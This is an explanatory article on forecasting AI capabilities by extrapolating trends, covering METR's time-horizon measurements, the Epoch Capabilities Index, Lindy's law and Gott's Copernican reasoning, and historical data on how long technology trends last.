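# Forecasting AI by assuming that current trends continue

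## What does it mean to forecast that current AI trends will continue?

Trend extrapolation means measuring how fast something has been changing and assuming it will keep changing at that rate. Demographers use it to forecast populations, and chip makers use it to forecast transistor counts. It suits AI because language models, the programs behind chatbots, have improved at a fairly regular pace since OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019. The resulting forecast is called a trend baseline. Forecasters start with it, then consider whether a new law, a war or a chip shortage will change the pace. A break in trend is a lasting speedup or slowdown, so one late product launch doesn't count.

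Much of the discussion concerns the growth in AI models' time horizons, which METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimates for new models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) found that GPT-2 had a 50% time horizon of two seconds and that o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025, had one of 110 minutes. Between the two models, the horizon doubled about every seven months.

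### Three meanings of "default"

People who forecast "by default" do not always say what they are holding constant. They may assume that the current state will persist, so if the best model can manage a five-hour task today, it will manage a five-hour task next year. They may assume that the rate of change will stay the same, so the length of task the best model can manage will keep growing at its past rate. Or they may assume that the rate will keep changing as it has been, so a trend that has been speeding up will continue to speed up.

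These assumptions lead to very different forecasts. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that in late 2025 the longest horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. If the horizon keeps doubling every seven months, it will be 5 × 2^(13/7), or about 18 hours, 13 months later at the end of 2026. After seven years, or 12 doublings, it will be 5 × 2^12, or about 20,000 hours. That is ten years of one person's work, at roughly 2,000 working hours a year.

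| Assumption, starting from 5 hours | After 13 months | After seven years |
|---|---|---|
| The horizon stays where it is | 5 hours | 5 hours |
| It gains the same number of hours each year as it has on average since 2019 | 6 hours | 10 hours |
| It doubles every seven months | 18 hours | 20,000 hours |
| The first doubling takes seven months, each later one 10% longer than the last | 17 hours | 1,500 hours |
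| The first doubling takes seven months, each later one 10% less than the last | 19 hours | no finite value |

The second row is there because "the same rate" could also mean the same number of hours added each year. Between GPT-2 and Opus 4.5 the horizon grew by about three quarters of an hour a year on average. Extending that figure would be a poor choice because nearly all of the growth came at the end. This is typical of exponential growth, in which the horizon is multiplied by a fixed amount in each period, so the number of hours added keeps rising. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an exponential curve fitted the models it had measured up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a faster-than-exponential curve.

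The bottom row follows from the assumption, although it looks like a mistake. Doubling times of 7, 6.3, 5.7 months and so on never add up to more than 70 months, however many there are, so the curve passes every finite number within six years. No real quantity can do that, so the trend must break before then. The middle column matters more in practice. After 13 months the last three rows are within two hours of one another, too close for any existing measurement to tell apart, although by year seven they are completely different.

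Forecasters take seriously the possibility that AI progress will keep accelerating. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, it found that capabilities at Anthropic had advanced about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the previous twelve months. Cotra argues that if such acceleration compounds, naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Cotra's argument is also an extrapolation, but it assumes that the rate of progress will keep increasing, whereas a trend baseline assumes that the current rate will continue.

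### A boring assumption with a dramatic result

Forecasting that current AI trends will continue means assuming that the causes already at work will carry on and that no new cause will enter. Those existing causes change over time. Ideas for better models get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. According to Cotra, the older pace of progress was steady because companies kept hiring more researchers and buying more computing power, which roughly made up for the increasing difficulty. Assuming that the trend line stays straight therefore also means assuming that companies will keep increasing their spending and staff as they have been doing.

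A forecast that assumes "no new cause" still allows for new inventions. In 2024, developers began to release reasoning models, trained to work through a problem step by step before answering. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer for policymakers, treats their arrival as a breakthrough that may have shortened the doubling time. A line fitted to data from 2019 onward already includes the effect of that invention, along with every earlier one. Extending the line means assuming that inventions will keep arriving about as often, and matter about as much, as before.

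The same explainer starts from a horizon of 12 hours in early 2026 and projects that the horizon will reach a week in 2028, a month the year after and a full year by 2031. These dates are right if a week means all 168 hours, but Kwa and colleagues count a month as 167 hours because people do not work around the clock. Counting that way and starting from five hours in late 2025, the trend reaches month-long tasks towards the end of 2028 and year-long tasks around the end of 2030.

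The 20,000-hour figure for 2032 is sound arithmetic, but it is much weaker as a description of what a machine would be doing then, because it is unclear what would count as a single task lasting ten working years. METR does not count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could do one each. Cotra doubts that many very long tasks are single tasks in this sense. Debugging one program is a job for one person, but a team can divide a month-long project, and nearly always does divide a project of several years. If most big projects are bundles of jobs lasting a few weeks, a model that reliably handles 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size, and the difference between 2,000 hours and 20,000 would mean little. Cotra expects that dividing projects this way will probably not work completely, because people on a long project also rely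 on a shared sense of the whole that no task list captures.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with a collection of tasks. Kwa and colleagues used 170, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Writing a program to convert data from one format to another, by working out the rules from examples, takes 56 minutes. One eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster.

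METR then hired professionals, with about five years of experience on average, and timed them doing the tasks. The study drew on more than 800 of their attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. One very slow person distorts this kind of average less than the ordinary kind. For 21 tasks, the researchers had no human times and used their own estimates.

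Next, each model attempts the same tasks, about eight times per task in the original study. The model runs inside a scaffold, software that lets it issue commands and see the results. Every attempt counts as a success or a failure. For tasks with graded scores, the pass mark represents human performance.

From these results METR fits a curve for each model:

P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the human time for the task, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Fitting the curve gives h and β. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve crosses 80%. Kwa and colleagues found that it was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon but doubled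 at nearly the same pace, every 204 days compared with 207 for the 50% horizon.

METR's last step is to plot each model's horizon against its release date, with the horizon on a logarithmic scale. On this scale every doubling takes up the same height, whether from one minute to two or from ten hours to twenty. Exponential growth therefore appears as a straight line whose steepness gives the doubling time, and a break in the trend would appear as a bend. On an ordinary scale, exponential growth looks flat for years and then seems to shoot up, at a point that depends mostly on where the chart ends.

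The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their level, which helps with extrapolation. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were off by as much as individual people differ. With a seven-month doubling time, an error of that size moves any forecast date by about eight months, and a tenfold error moves it by just under two years. The reanalysis could not test whether METR assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, which could also change the doubling time.

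A model's time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model can run on its own. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length, so a model with a two-hour horizon won't necessarily succeed half the time on every two-hour task. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for people new to the project, and someone who already knows the code would often be much faster.

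The method has also had trouble measuring more capable models. METR acknowledges in its *Progress Report* (2026) that the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less, and by May 2026 it was warning that readings above 16 hours were unreliable. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. METR added longer tasks for its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that the best models had by then reached about a human work week. That is roughly double the 18 hours in the worked example.

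### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Time horizons cover a narrow range of work. A second measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), is meant to summarise a model's general ability. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, created it because most benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) are useful for only one to three years before the best models score close to full marks. In March 2023, GPT-4 scored 92% on a set of school-level word problems but 1% on a mock version of a mathematics olympiad qualifier. By August 2025, GPT-5 scored 87% on the mock qualifier and solved a quarter of the problems in a far harder collection called FrontierMath. None of these tests could have tracked progress over the whole period.

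The current version of the index combines scores from 41 benchmarks, by Epoch AI's count. Epoch AI assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. It multiplies that gap by a slope specific to the benchmark, then converts the result to a score with the same logistic function that METR uses. It estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that best fit all the known scores. Scores from models that have taken both an easy benchmark and a hard one allow Epoch AI to place the two on the same scale.

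The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has no natural zero or maximum, and only differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch AI set the scale so that the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. When the index came out, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the METR time horizon. Forecasting that ECI scores will rise by the same number of points each year is therefore much the same as forecasting that the time horizon will grow exponentially, and both assume a steady rate of progress.

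*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the ECI to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100, because the statistical model determines the size of the intervals. If so, whether progress on the ECI is steady depends partly on how its designers chose to space the scale. Measuring tasks in hours of human work avoids this problem because an hour is a fixed unit, though the choice of tasks can still be disputed.

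### From a baseline to a forecast

A baseline is an input to a forecast, and the two can differ even when a forecaster trusts the trend. In January 2026 Cotra calculated that the long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Her median forecast was higher, at 24 hours, because recent doublings might have been faster than the long-run average. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th was 40. The baseline was a single number without probabilities, so to make a forecast she had to judge which way it was likely to be wrong, and by how much.

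A scenario built around the most likely year for an event can be set earlier than the median forecast. *AI 2027*, published by Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors in April 2025, is a detailed story in which AI surpasses human researchers during 2027. Many readers thought the group expected this to happen in 2027. In a November 2025 note, which *AI Forecasting* quotes, the group explained that 2027 had been its most likely year and that its medians were somewhat later. The median is later than the most likely year when the event could happen long after that year but not long before it. Suppose someone gives 2027 a 15% chance, the next four years 13%, 11%, 9% and 7%, and spreads the rest over the decades after. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2031.

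Some scenarios are not presented as likely, so it would be a mistake to score them as failed predictions. In one from CFG, a European think tank, investors lose their enthusiasm and private money for huge new training facilities runs out. Officials can use it to test a plan against a future they might otherwise ignore, and organisations often write such scenarios in sets for that reason.

In a June 2026 post, Kokotajlo recommended starting from the trend and then asking why it might bend. A forecaster who expects faster or slower progress than the trend therefore has to name something that would cause it. In the same post, he remarked that "nothing ever happens" works well as a rule for short-term political questions. The two pieces of advice are compatible because different things persist in politics and AI. Over a few months, most governments stay in office and most threatened wars do not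 start, so the current state of affairs is a good guess. In AI, it was the rate of progress that had persisted, so applying "nothing ever happens" at the end of 2025 would have meant predicting another year of five-hour horizons.

Having no reason to expect a trend to change doesn't guarantee that it will continue. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, Carlini (2025) saw no sign that language models were slowing down. He thought it entirely possible that they would keep improving, but also that something could turn out harder than expected and the whole approach could fail. He recommended wide margins of error. How wide they should be depends partly on how long trends like this one tend to last. Some people estimate this with Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something of unknown lifespan will last about as long again as it already has.

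## How long should a trend be expected to last?

The blogger Scott Alexander applied Lindy's law to AI in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, published on Astral Codex Ten in May 2026. He was answering people who dismiss AI forecasts because every exponential eventually flattens into an S-curve. Alexander agrees that exponentials must flatten, but this doesn't establish when, and forecasters have often predicted it years too early.

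To estimate when the trend will end, Alexander considers someone who treats AI progress as a black box. Forecasters know what data centres cost, but they are less sure how long researchers will keep finding new sources of training data, and nobody can say for certain why larger models keep getting better or whether that will stop. For someone who distrusts every attempt to model these factors, Alexander proposes Lindy's law as a default. Most people date the current era of AI from 2019, so the trend was seven years old in 2026. He therefore expects it to continue for another seven years "on average", with a 22% chance that it ends within two.

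The 22% is the chance of a break in either direction, so it includes speedups as well as slowdowns.

### Where the 22% comes from

Alexander assumes that the lifespans of trends follow a Pareto distribution, in which very long lifespans are uncommon but not negligible. The chance that a trend lasts longer than s years is (m/s)^a, where m is the shortest possible lifespan and the exponent a sets how quickly the chance falls as s grows. For a trend that has already lasted t years, the chance of surviving x more is the chance of lasting t + x years divided by the chance of lasting t. The m cancels, which leaves:

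P(ends within x years) = 1 − (t/(t + x))^a

With t = 7, x = 2 and a = 1, this is 1 − 7/9, or 22%. Alexander does not mention an exponent, but only a = 1 gives his figure, and other exponents give quite different answers for the same trend.

| Exponent a | Chance it ends within two years | Median time left | Mean time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12% | 21 years | infinite |
| 1 | 22% | 7 years | infinite |
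| 2 | 40% | 2.9 years | 7 years |

The trend has an even chance of lasting longer than the median. The mean is infinite in the first two rows because of the small chance that the trend lasts extremely long. With an exponent of 1, the trend has a one-in-ten chance of reaching the age of 70, one in a hundred of reaching 700 and one in a thousand of reaching 7,000. Each tenfold step is ten times less likely but ten times longer, so each adds about the same amount to the mean, and there is no limit to the number of steps.

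"On average, another seven years" is therefore imprecise. It is consistent with the 22% chance of the trend ending within two years only if "average" means the median. If it means the mean, the exponent has to be 2, which raises that chance to 40% and gives the trend about an even chance of ending within three years. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord 2023) shows that the two versions of the rule are incompatible. Benoît Mandelbrot, who named the rule in 1982, stated it for the mean, but Alexander's figure comes from the median version.

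There is a reasonable argument for an exponent of 1. Suppose that the trend has the same hazard rate every year, meaning the same chance of breaking if it is still running, but nobody knows what that rate is. At the start, every rate between zero and some maximum K seems equally likely. A trend with a high hazard rate would probably have broken early, so each year it survives makes the lower rates more plausible. Ord averages over all the possible rates and finds that the chance of lasting t years is:

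S(t) = (1 − e^(−Kt))/(Kt)

When Kt is large, this is very close to 1/(Kt), a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1. The trend itself is no more durable at seven years old than it was at one, but the forecaster has learned more about it.

Pierre-Simon Laplace reached nearly the same result in the early nineteenth century by imagining draws from an urn with an unknown mix of black and white balls. He calculated that after n white balls in a row, the chance that the next is black is 1/(n + 2). If each year without a break counts as a white ball, a seven-year-old trend has an 11% chance of breaking in its eighth year and a 20% chance of breaking in its eighth or ninth.

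Small changes to the assumptions move these numbers. A forecaster who is sure from the start that the hazard rate is no higher than 20% a year should put the chance of a break within two years at 14%. If the hazard rate instead rises in proportion to the trend's age, perhaps because each doubling takes more money and electricity than the last, Ord's formula gives an exponent of 2 and the chance is 40%. If it rises exponentially, as people's risk of death does in later life, Lindy's law no longer holds. The writer Nassim Taleb suggested that a thing's robustness drifts up and down at random and that the thing ends when its robustness hits a floor, which gives an exponent of 0.5. Someone who knows nothing about why AI progress continues has no way to choose among these accounts.

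Under Lindy's law with an exponent of 1, a forecast 13 months ahead has a 13% chance of being upset by a break in the trend. For a forecast seven years ahead, such as the one of a 20,000-hour time horizon in 2032, the chance is 50%.

### Gott and the Berlin Wall

Alexander explains the rule with geysers. Suppose a geyser last erupted 100,000 years ago. It would be a great coincidence to walk past in the last hour of such a long wait, so an eruption in the next hour is very unlikely. If the geyser last erupted ten minutes ago, an eruption in the next hour is likely. With an exponent of 1, the chance is 60/70, or 86%.

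This way of reasoning goes back to *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects*, a 1993 paper in *Nature* by the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott. He had first tried it on a visit to the Berlin Wall in 1969, an episode that Caves (2000) quotes at length in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*. The Wall was eight years old. Gott saw nothing special about the timing of his visit, so he gave himself a 50% chance of having arrived in the middle half of the Wall's life. At the start of that half, a quarter of the Wall's life would be over and it would have three times its age left, while at the end, three quarters would be over and it would have a third of its age left. He told a friend that the Wall had a 50% chance of lasting between two and two-thirds and 24 more years, and it came down 20 years later.

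The *Nature* paper uses 95% instead of 50%. The middle 95% of a lifespan leaves out one fortieth at each end. If one fortieth has passed, 39 fortieths remain, so the future is 39 times as long as the past. If 39 fortieths have passed, the future is one thirty-ninth as long as the past. For a seven-year-old AI trend, the 95% interval runs from about two months to 273 years, and the 50% interval runs from two years and four months to 21 years. In general, the chance that something lasts at least another Y times its present age is 1/(1 + Y), which is the Pareto formula with an exponent of 1.

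Gott has checked the method against real cases. *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (Gott, 2007) reports on all 313 heads of state and government in power on the day the *Nature* paper came out. Assuming that no leader would stay in office past the age of 100, 312 of the outcomes could be determined by then, and 94.55% of those fell within the 95% interval. Gott also tracked the 44 plays and musicals running in New York on that day. According to Ord, 42 of them had closed by 2016, all within the interval.

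These results are less impressive than they sound because the intervals are so wide. Caves, a physicist, suggests looking at the high probabilities the rule gives to very long lifespans. *Cats* had been running for 17 years in November 1999, so the rule gave it a one-in-five chance of running for at least another 68 years, but it closed the following year. Under the rule, a woman turning 50 would have an even chance of reaching 100 and a one-in-three chance of reaching 150.

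### Why the random-moment argument fails

Caves also thinks that Gott's derivation is wrong. If you know that something is under way but not how long it has been going, you have an even chance of being in the first half of its life, but you cannot predict anything from that. Learning its age rules out every shorter lifespan but does not change the relative chances of the longer ones. For example, if you know that a timer runs for 30 minutes and has been ticking for 20, you know that it has ten minutes left, whereas Gott's formula gives a two-thirds chance that it has ten minutes or more.

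*Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves, 2008) describes a bet that Caves offered Gott in 1999. Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his physics department, and six of the dogs were more than ten years old. He offered to bet $1,000 on each of the six that it would not live to twice its age, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour. Gott's rule gave each dog an even chance of reaching that age, so by his own rule Gott stood to gain $3,000 on average. He declined. By June 2008 all six dogs had died, and Caves would have won every bet.

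Gott replied that the oldest dogs in a group are special by definition, and that his formula works for a dog chosen at random. Ord shows how both are right. If you guessed every year of every dog's life that it would live for as many more years as it had already lived, half of your guesses would be too high and half too low, whatever the lifespans of dogs were. But nearly all your guesses would be too high for old dogs and too low for puppies.

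The random-moment argument therefore doesn't help in forecasting AI. Forecasters already know roughly how old the trend is, so the forecast depends entirely on how long they believe such trends last. Caves accepts Gott's rule as the "best bet" when something has no identifiable time scale, that is, when nothing about it suggests years rather than days or centuries. Most human institutions do have one, because their managers and supporters change over a generation or so. *Nature* was 123 years old in 1993, and Gott's rule gave it a 50% chance of lasting another 123 years. Caves calculates that the chance would be 13% if the journal had a constant one-in-60 chance of closing each year, based on a time scale of 60 years, roughly a human lifetime. A compromise, in which the yearly chance of closing falls as the journal ages but the 60-year time scale still matters, gives about 30%.

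AI progress has its own time scales. Power stations and chip factories take years to build, and a company can multiply its spending only so many times before it runs out of investors' money. Almost everyone who forecasts AI knows more about the process than the rule assumes.

Gott's formula applies only if we observe a trend at a random point in its life. He would not use it at a wedding to predict how long the marriage will last, because the guests have come to see it begin. Interest in AI trends is not spread randomly over time either. People began to argue about how long this one would last when it was producing startling results, which may have been when it was steepest. If so, more of the trend is already behind us than the formula implies. An S-curve makes its largest absolute gains halfway up, when its doubling time is already twice what it was at the start. METR's time horizons had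 not slowed in that way by late 2026. The bias could also run in the other direction, since METR published its chart only in March 2025 and may have caught the trend early.

### When did the trend begin?

Even someone who accepts the rule needs to know how old the trend is. Seven years is the age of GPT-2, the first model in METR's series, so it may reflect when the measurements started more than when the progress did. The results for other starting points, all with an exponent of 1, are below.

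| Counting from | Age in 2026 | Chance of a break within two years | Even odds of a break by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, when a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin | 14 years | 13% | 2040 |
| 2017, when Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models | 9 years | 18% | 2035 |
| 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2 | 7 years | 22% | 2033 |
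| 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared | 2 years | 50% | 2028 |

If the exponent also varies from 0.5 to 2, the chance of a break within two years can range from 6% to 75%.

The last row is for people who think a faster trend began in 2024. A break in that trend might only mean a return to the older, slower pace, so the 50% is compatible with years of further progress. But on their view, the trend that began in 2019 already broke upwards after about five years, so they can't consistently extrapolate the faster pace and also cite the seven-year record as evidence that it will last.

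Alexander uses other starting points for other questions. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, also from May 2026, he asks when researchers will next invent something as important as the transformer. The transformer was nine years old, so he expects the next such invention in about nine years, with a 25% chance that it comes within three. For an advance on the scale of deep learning, which he dates to 2010, he gets sixteen years, with a 25% chance within five. With an exponent of 1, the 25% point is always a third of the age. He then argues that both will probably come sooner than the rule predicts, because the number of AI researchers has grown at an unprecedented pace. This adjustment is sensible, but it relies on knowledge of how AI research works, so he is no longer treating the field as a black box.

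### How long have technology trends lasted?

Nobody has shown that technology trends have Pareto lifespans, and there is little data on how long they last. In *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023), AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, examined long-term data on 11 measures of technology, including tractor fuel efficiency, the land speed record and the longest bridge span. It identified, by eye, 23 periods of progress, which lasted from 5 to 78 years with an average of 20, and 18 plateaus, which lasted 21 years on average.

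The dates that AI Impacts lists allow a rough test of Lindy's law. Nineteen periods of progress lasted longer than seven years, if we count those still under way at the end of a record as ending there. The median one continued for another nine years, not far from the seven that the law predicts. Five of the nineteen lasted more than 28 years in total, and the law predicts about five. The law also predicts that about four would stop between seven and nine years, and none did. However, two other periods stopped at almost exactly seven years, and the dates are approximate.

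Lindy's law fits less well at other ages. Among the periods that lasted more than ten years, the median one had eight years left, and among those that lasted more than fifteen, it had ten. Under Lindy's law, the time left should have doubled between the ages of seven and fourteen, but it barely changed. A constant hazard rate of about 8% a year would fit these few cases better. At that rate, a trend of any age would have about a 15% chance of breaking within two years.

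Both figures probably understate how often trends break in the sense that matters for AI. AI Impacts counted a period as progress as long as the record kept visibly improving, so a technology's rate of improvement could halve without ending the period. The shortest period it found was also five years long, and it may have missed shorter ones.

*Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* (Burg and Ausubel, 2021) examines how many transistors Intel fitted into a given area of its processors between 1959 and 2013. Density rose in six waves. In each wave it grew at least tenfold within about six years, then hardly at all for at least three. An observer six years into a wave who applied Lindy's law would have expected six more years of rapid growth, but growth would have nearly stopped. Someone who extended the average rate from several decades would have forecast well. The AI trend covers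 seven years, about as long as one of Intel's growth phases, which is too short to show whether it is a long trend or the first part of a series of waves.

Marketing researchers have found similar stops and starts elsewhere. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) studied 25 technologies used in lighting, printers, monitors, computer memory, data transfer and car batteries. The researchers hid the most recent five years of each record and tried to predict them from the earlier years. The median error was 12% for extending an exponential curve, 6% for assuming that performance would not change, and 5% for their own model, in which a technology improves in sudden steps with waits in between. When they added information such as the number of competing technologies, the exponential curve and their own model both had an error of 7%.

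A forecast of no change did well because commercial products in these markets often went years without improving. The same forecast would have failed badly for the best AI models, which have improved every year since 2019. The study is still a reason not to treat steady exponential growth as normal for technology. AI's record so far is unusually smooth by comparison, but Lindy's law doesn't account for that because it considers only how long a trend has lasted.

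### Looking inside the black box

Alexander writes that the best way to predict when a trend will end is to understand the process that produces it, rather than start by treating it as a black box. For example, an epidemiologist who knows how fast a disease spreads and how many people can still catch it can forecast when cases will level off. Alexander is also unsure what a Pareto distribution would mean in the case of AI. He offers Lindy's law as a fallback for people who reject the existing models.

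According to Alexander, the people who model AI progress in detail think that companies can keep scaling up at the current rate for another few years. After that, progress may or may not speed up as AI takes over more of the research. A sceptic who rejects these models because they seem too optimistic, and instead uses Lindy's law to get an estimate of seven years, may end up expecting the current trend to last longer than the modellers do.

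Alexander uses this to put the burden of proof on anyone who says that AI will never reach some alarming level of ability. He says they should either present their own model or explain why they don't start from Lindy's law. This is a fair challenge to someone who is sure that progress is about to stop, since even an exponent of 2 gives only a 40% chance of a break within two years. It is a much weaker argument against doubting that the trend will last until 2033, because Lindy's law gives even odds that it won't.

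## Which trend should be continued?

Anyone who forecasts AI by continuing a trend has to decide what to measure, which years to take the rate from and what shape of curve to draw. These choices matter even over short periods. At the start of 2026, a forecaster using METR's figures could have expected the best time horizon at the end of the year to be either 20 hours or 110 hours.

### How fast do time horizons double?

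In January 2026 METR switched to a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, and recalculated the doubling time for several periods (METR 2026). METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The last column of the table projects the time horizon at the end of 2026, starting from five hours in late 2025 and applying each doubling time for 13 months.

| Models included | Set of tasks | Doubling time | Growth per year | Five hours becomes |
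|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | Original | 196 days | 3.6 times | 20 hours |
| Since 2023 | Original | 165 days | 4.6 times | 26 hours |
| Since 2023 | Version 1.1 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 41 hours |
| Since 2024 | Original | 109 days | 10 times | 62 hours |
| Since 2024 | Version 1.1 | 89 days | 17 times | 110 hours |
| November 2026 update | Expanded again | 3.6 months | 10 times | 61 hours |

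METR rounds the doubling time of 196 days to seven months, although it is closer to six and a half. Using a full seven months lowers the forecast for the end of 2026 from 20 hours to 18. A doubling time of four months raises it to 48 hours.

By the November update, about 12 months after Opus 4.5 came out, the best models had reached roughly a human work week, or 40 hours. Going from five hours to 40 takes three doublings, so each took four months on average. A seven-month doubling time would have given only 16 hours by then, and a 3.6-month doubling time would have given 50. The comparison is rough because the November update used longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. Horizons on companies' everyday work are also far shorter, as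 Naam (2026) points out in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

The choice of tasks can change the trend even when the models stay mostly the same. For models since 2023, the new tasks in version 1.1 cut the doubling time by a fifth. METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimates for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%, which made the trend line steeper. The 95% confidence intervals for the two doubling times, 129 to 211 days and 107 to 161 days, overlap a good deal. But they describe how much the result would vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and the two sets have many tasks in common. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. It had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest.

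Short periods also leave few models to fit a line through. When METR first suggested in 2025 that progress might have sped up the year before, it had six data points. A trend based on only two models is even less certain. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and the measured horizon rose from about five hours to about 12, which implies a doubling every two months. But Cotra reports a wide confidence interval for Opus 4.6, so the true rate could have been anything from almost no growth to a doubling every three weeks.

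For a forecast one or two years ahead, a doubling time of about four months is the better starting point. It matches the past year's growth and lies between METR's estimates for the periods since 2023 and since 2024. The case for it is weaker for longer forecasts. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, predicts that the pace will slow in 2026 or 2027 because of how companies have used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Companies could increase this training very quickly while it took up a small part of their computing budgets, but once it takes up a large part, it can grow only about as fast as the budgets. METR's measurements had shown no such slowdown by November 2026.

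### What counts as a steady rate?

Benchmark percentages are a poor measure of how fast AI is improving. A model's score might rise from 2% to 4% on a hard test and from 10% to 20% on an easier one. The gain on the easier test is five times as large in percentage points, but the two gains can reflect nearly the same improvement.

This is clearer in terms of odds, the ratio of successes to failures. Raising a score from 2% to 4% changes the odds from 2:98 to 4:96, which slightly more than doubles them. Raising it from 10% to 20% changes them from 10:90 to 20:80, which multiplies them by 2.25. METR and Epoch AI both use the logistic function, which treats equal multiplications of the odds as equal steps.

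METR's formula also relates these steps to time horizons. It sets a model's odds of success on a task equal to (h/t)^β, where h is the model's 50% horizon and t is the time the task takes a human. Doubling the horizon therefore multiplies the odds on every task by 2^β. The 80% horizon is four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, and an 80% chance of success means odds of four to one, so β is between about 0.8 and 1. One doubling of the horizon then multiplies the odds by 1.7 to 2. Raising the success rate from 2% to 4%, or from 10% to 20%, takes a little more than one doubling.

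Steady improvement can therefore produce very uneven gains in score. If a model's odds of success double every four months, a score that starts at 2% takes 16 months to reach 25%. It reaches 72% after another 12 months and 95% after 12 more. The score rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, although the odds grow at a constant rate throughout.

All this depends on the logistic function being the right one. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that this function is a convention and that others can fit benchmark data just as well. It also points out that every six percentage points gained on METR's whole set of tasks corresponds to about one doubling of the horizon, so the same progress can be plotted as a straight line in total score or an exponential in hours. Taken at face value, the hours would make Opus 4.6 a bigger advance than everything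 from GPT-2 to Opus 4.5, because it added about seven hours to the horizon, more than all earlier models had gained together. Hardly anyone would say that of a minor update.

The choice of axis matters most when people say that AI is "exploding" or "slowing down". It matters less for predicting when the horizon will pass a month, because the date is the same on any scale.

### The speed-up of 2024

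Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether the pace of progress had changed on four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, an index of maths benchmarks, and WeirdML, a coding test in which models get five attempts and no outside tools. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola, which becomes infinite at a particular date.

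A flexible curve can fit past data well and still forecast badly. The researchers therefore fitted each curve to only the earlier models and checked how well it predicted the next six months. They repeated this, adding one model at a time, until they ran out of data.

Three of the four measures showed strong evidence that progress had sped up. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, did best across the measures. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. WeirdML, the fourth measure, showed no speed-up, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change would have been hard to detect. The three measures that showed a speed-up mostly cover programming and maths, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well.

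A pair of straight lines means that AI progress moved from one steady rate to a faster one. But for each measure, Epoch AI found that several curves that keep getting steeper predicted about as well as the two lines did, so it could not settle on a single growth rate. A one-time speedup and a continuing acceleration look similar over two years but lead to very different forecasts for 2030.

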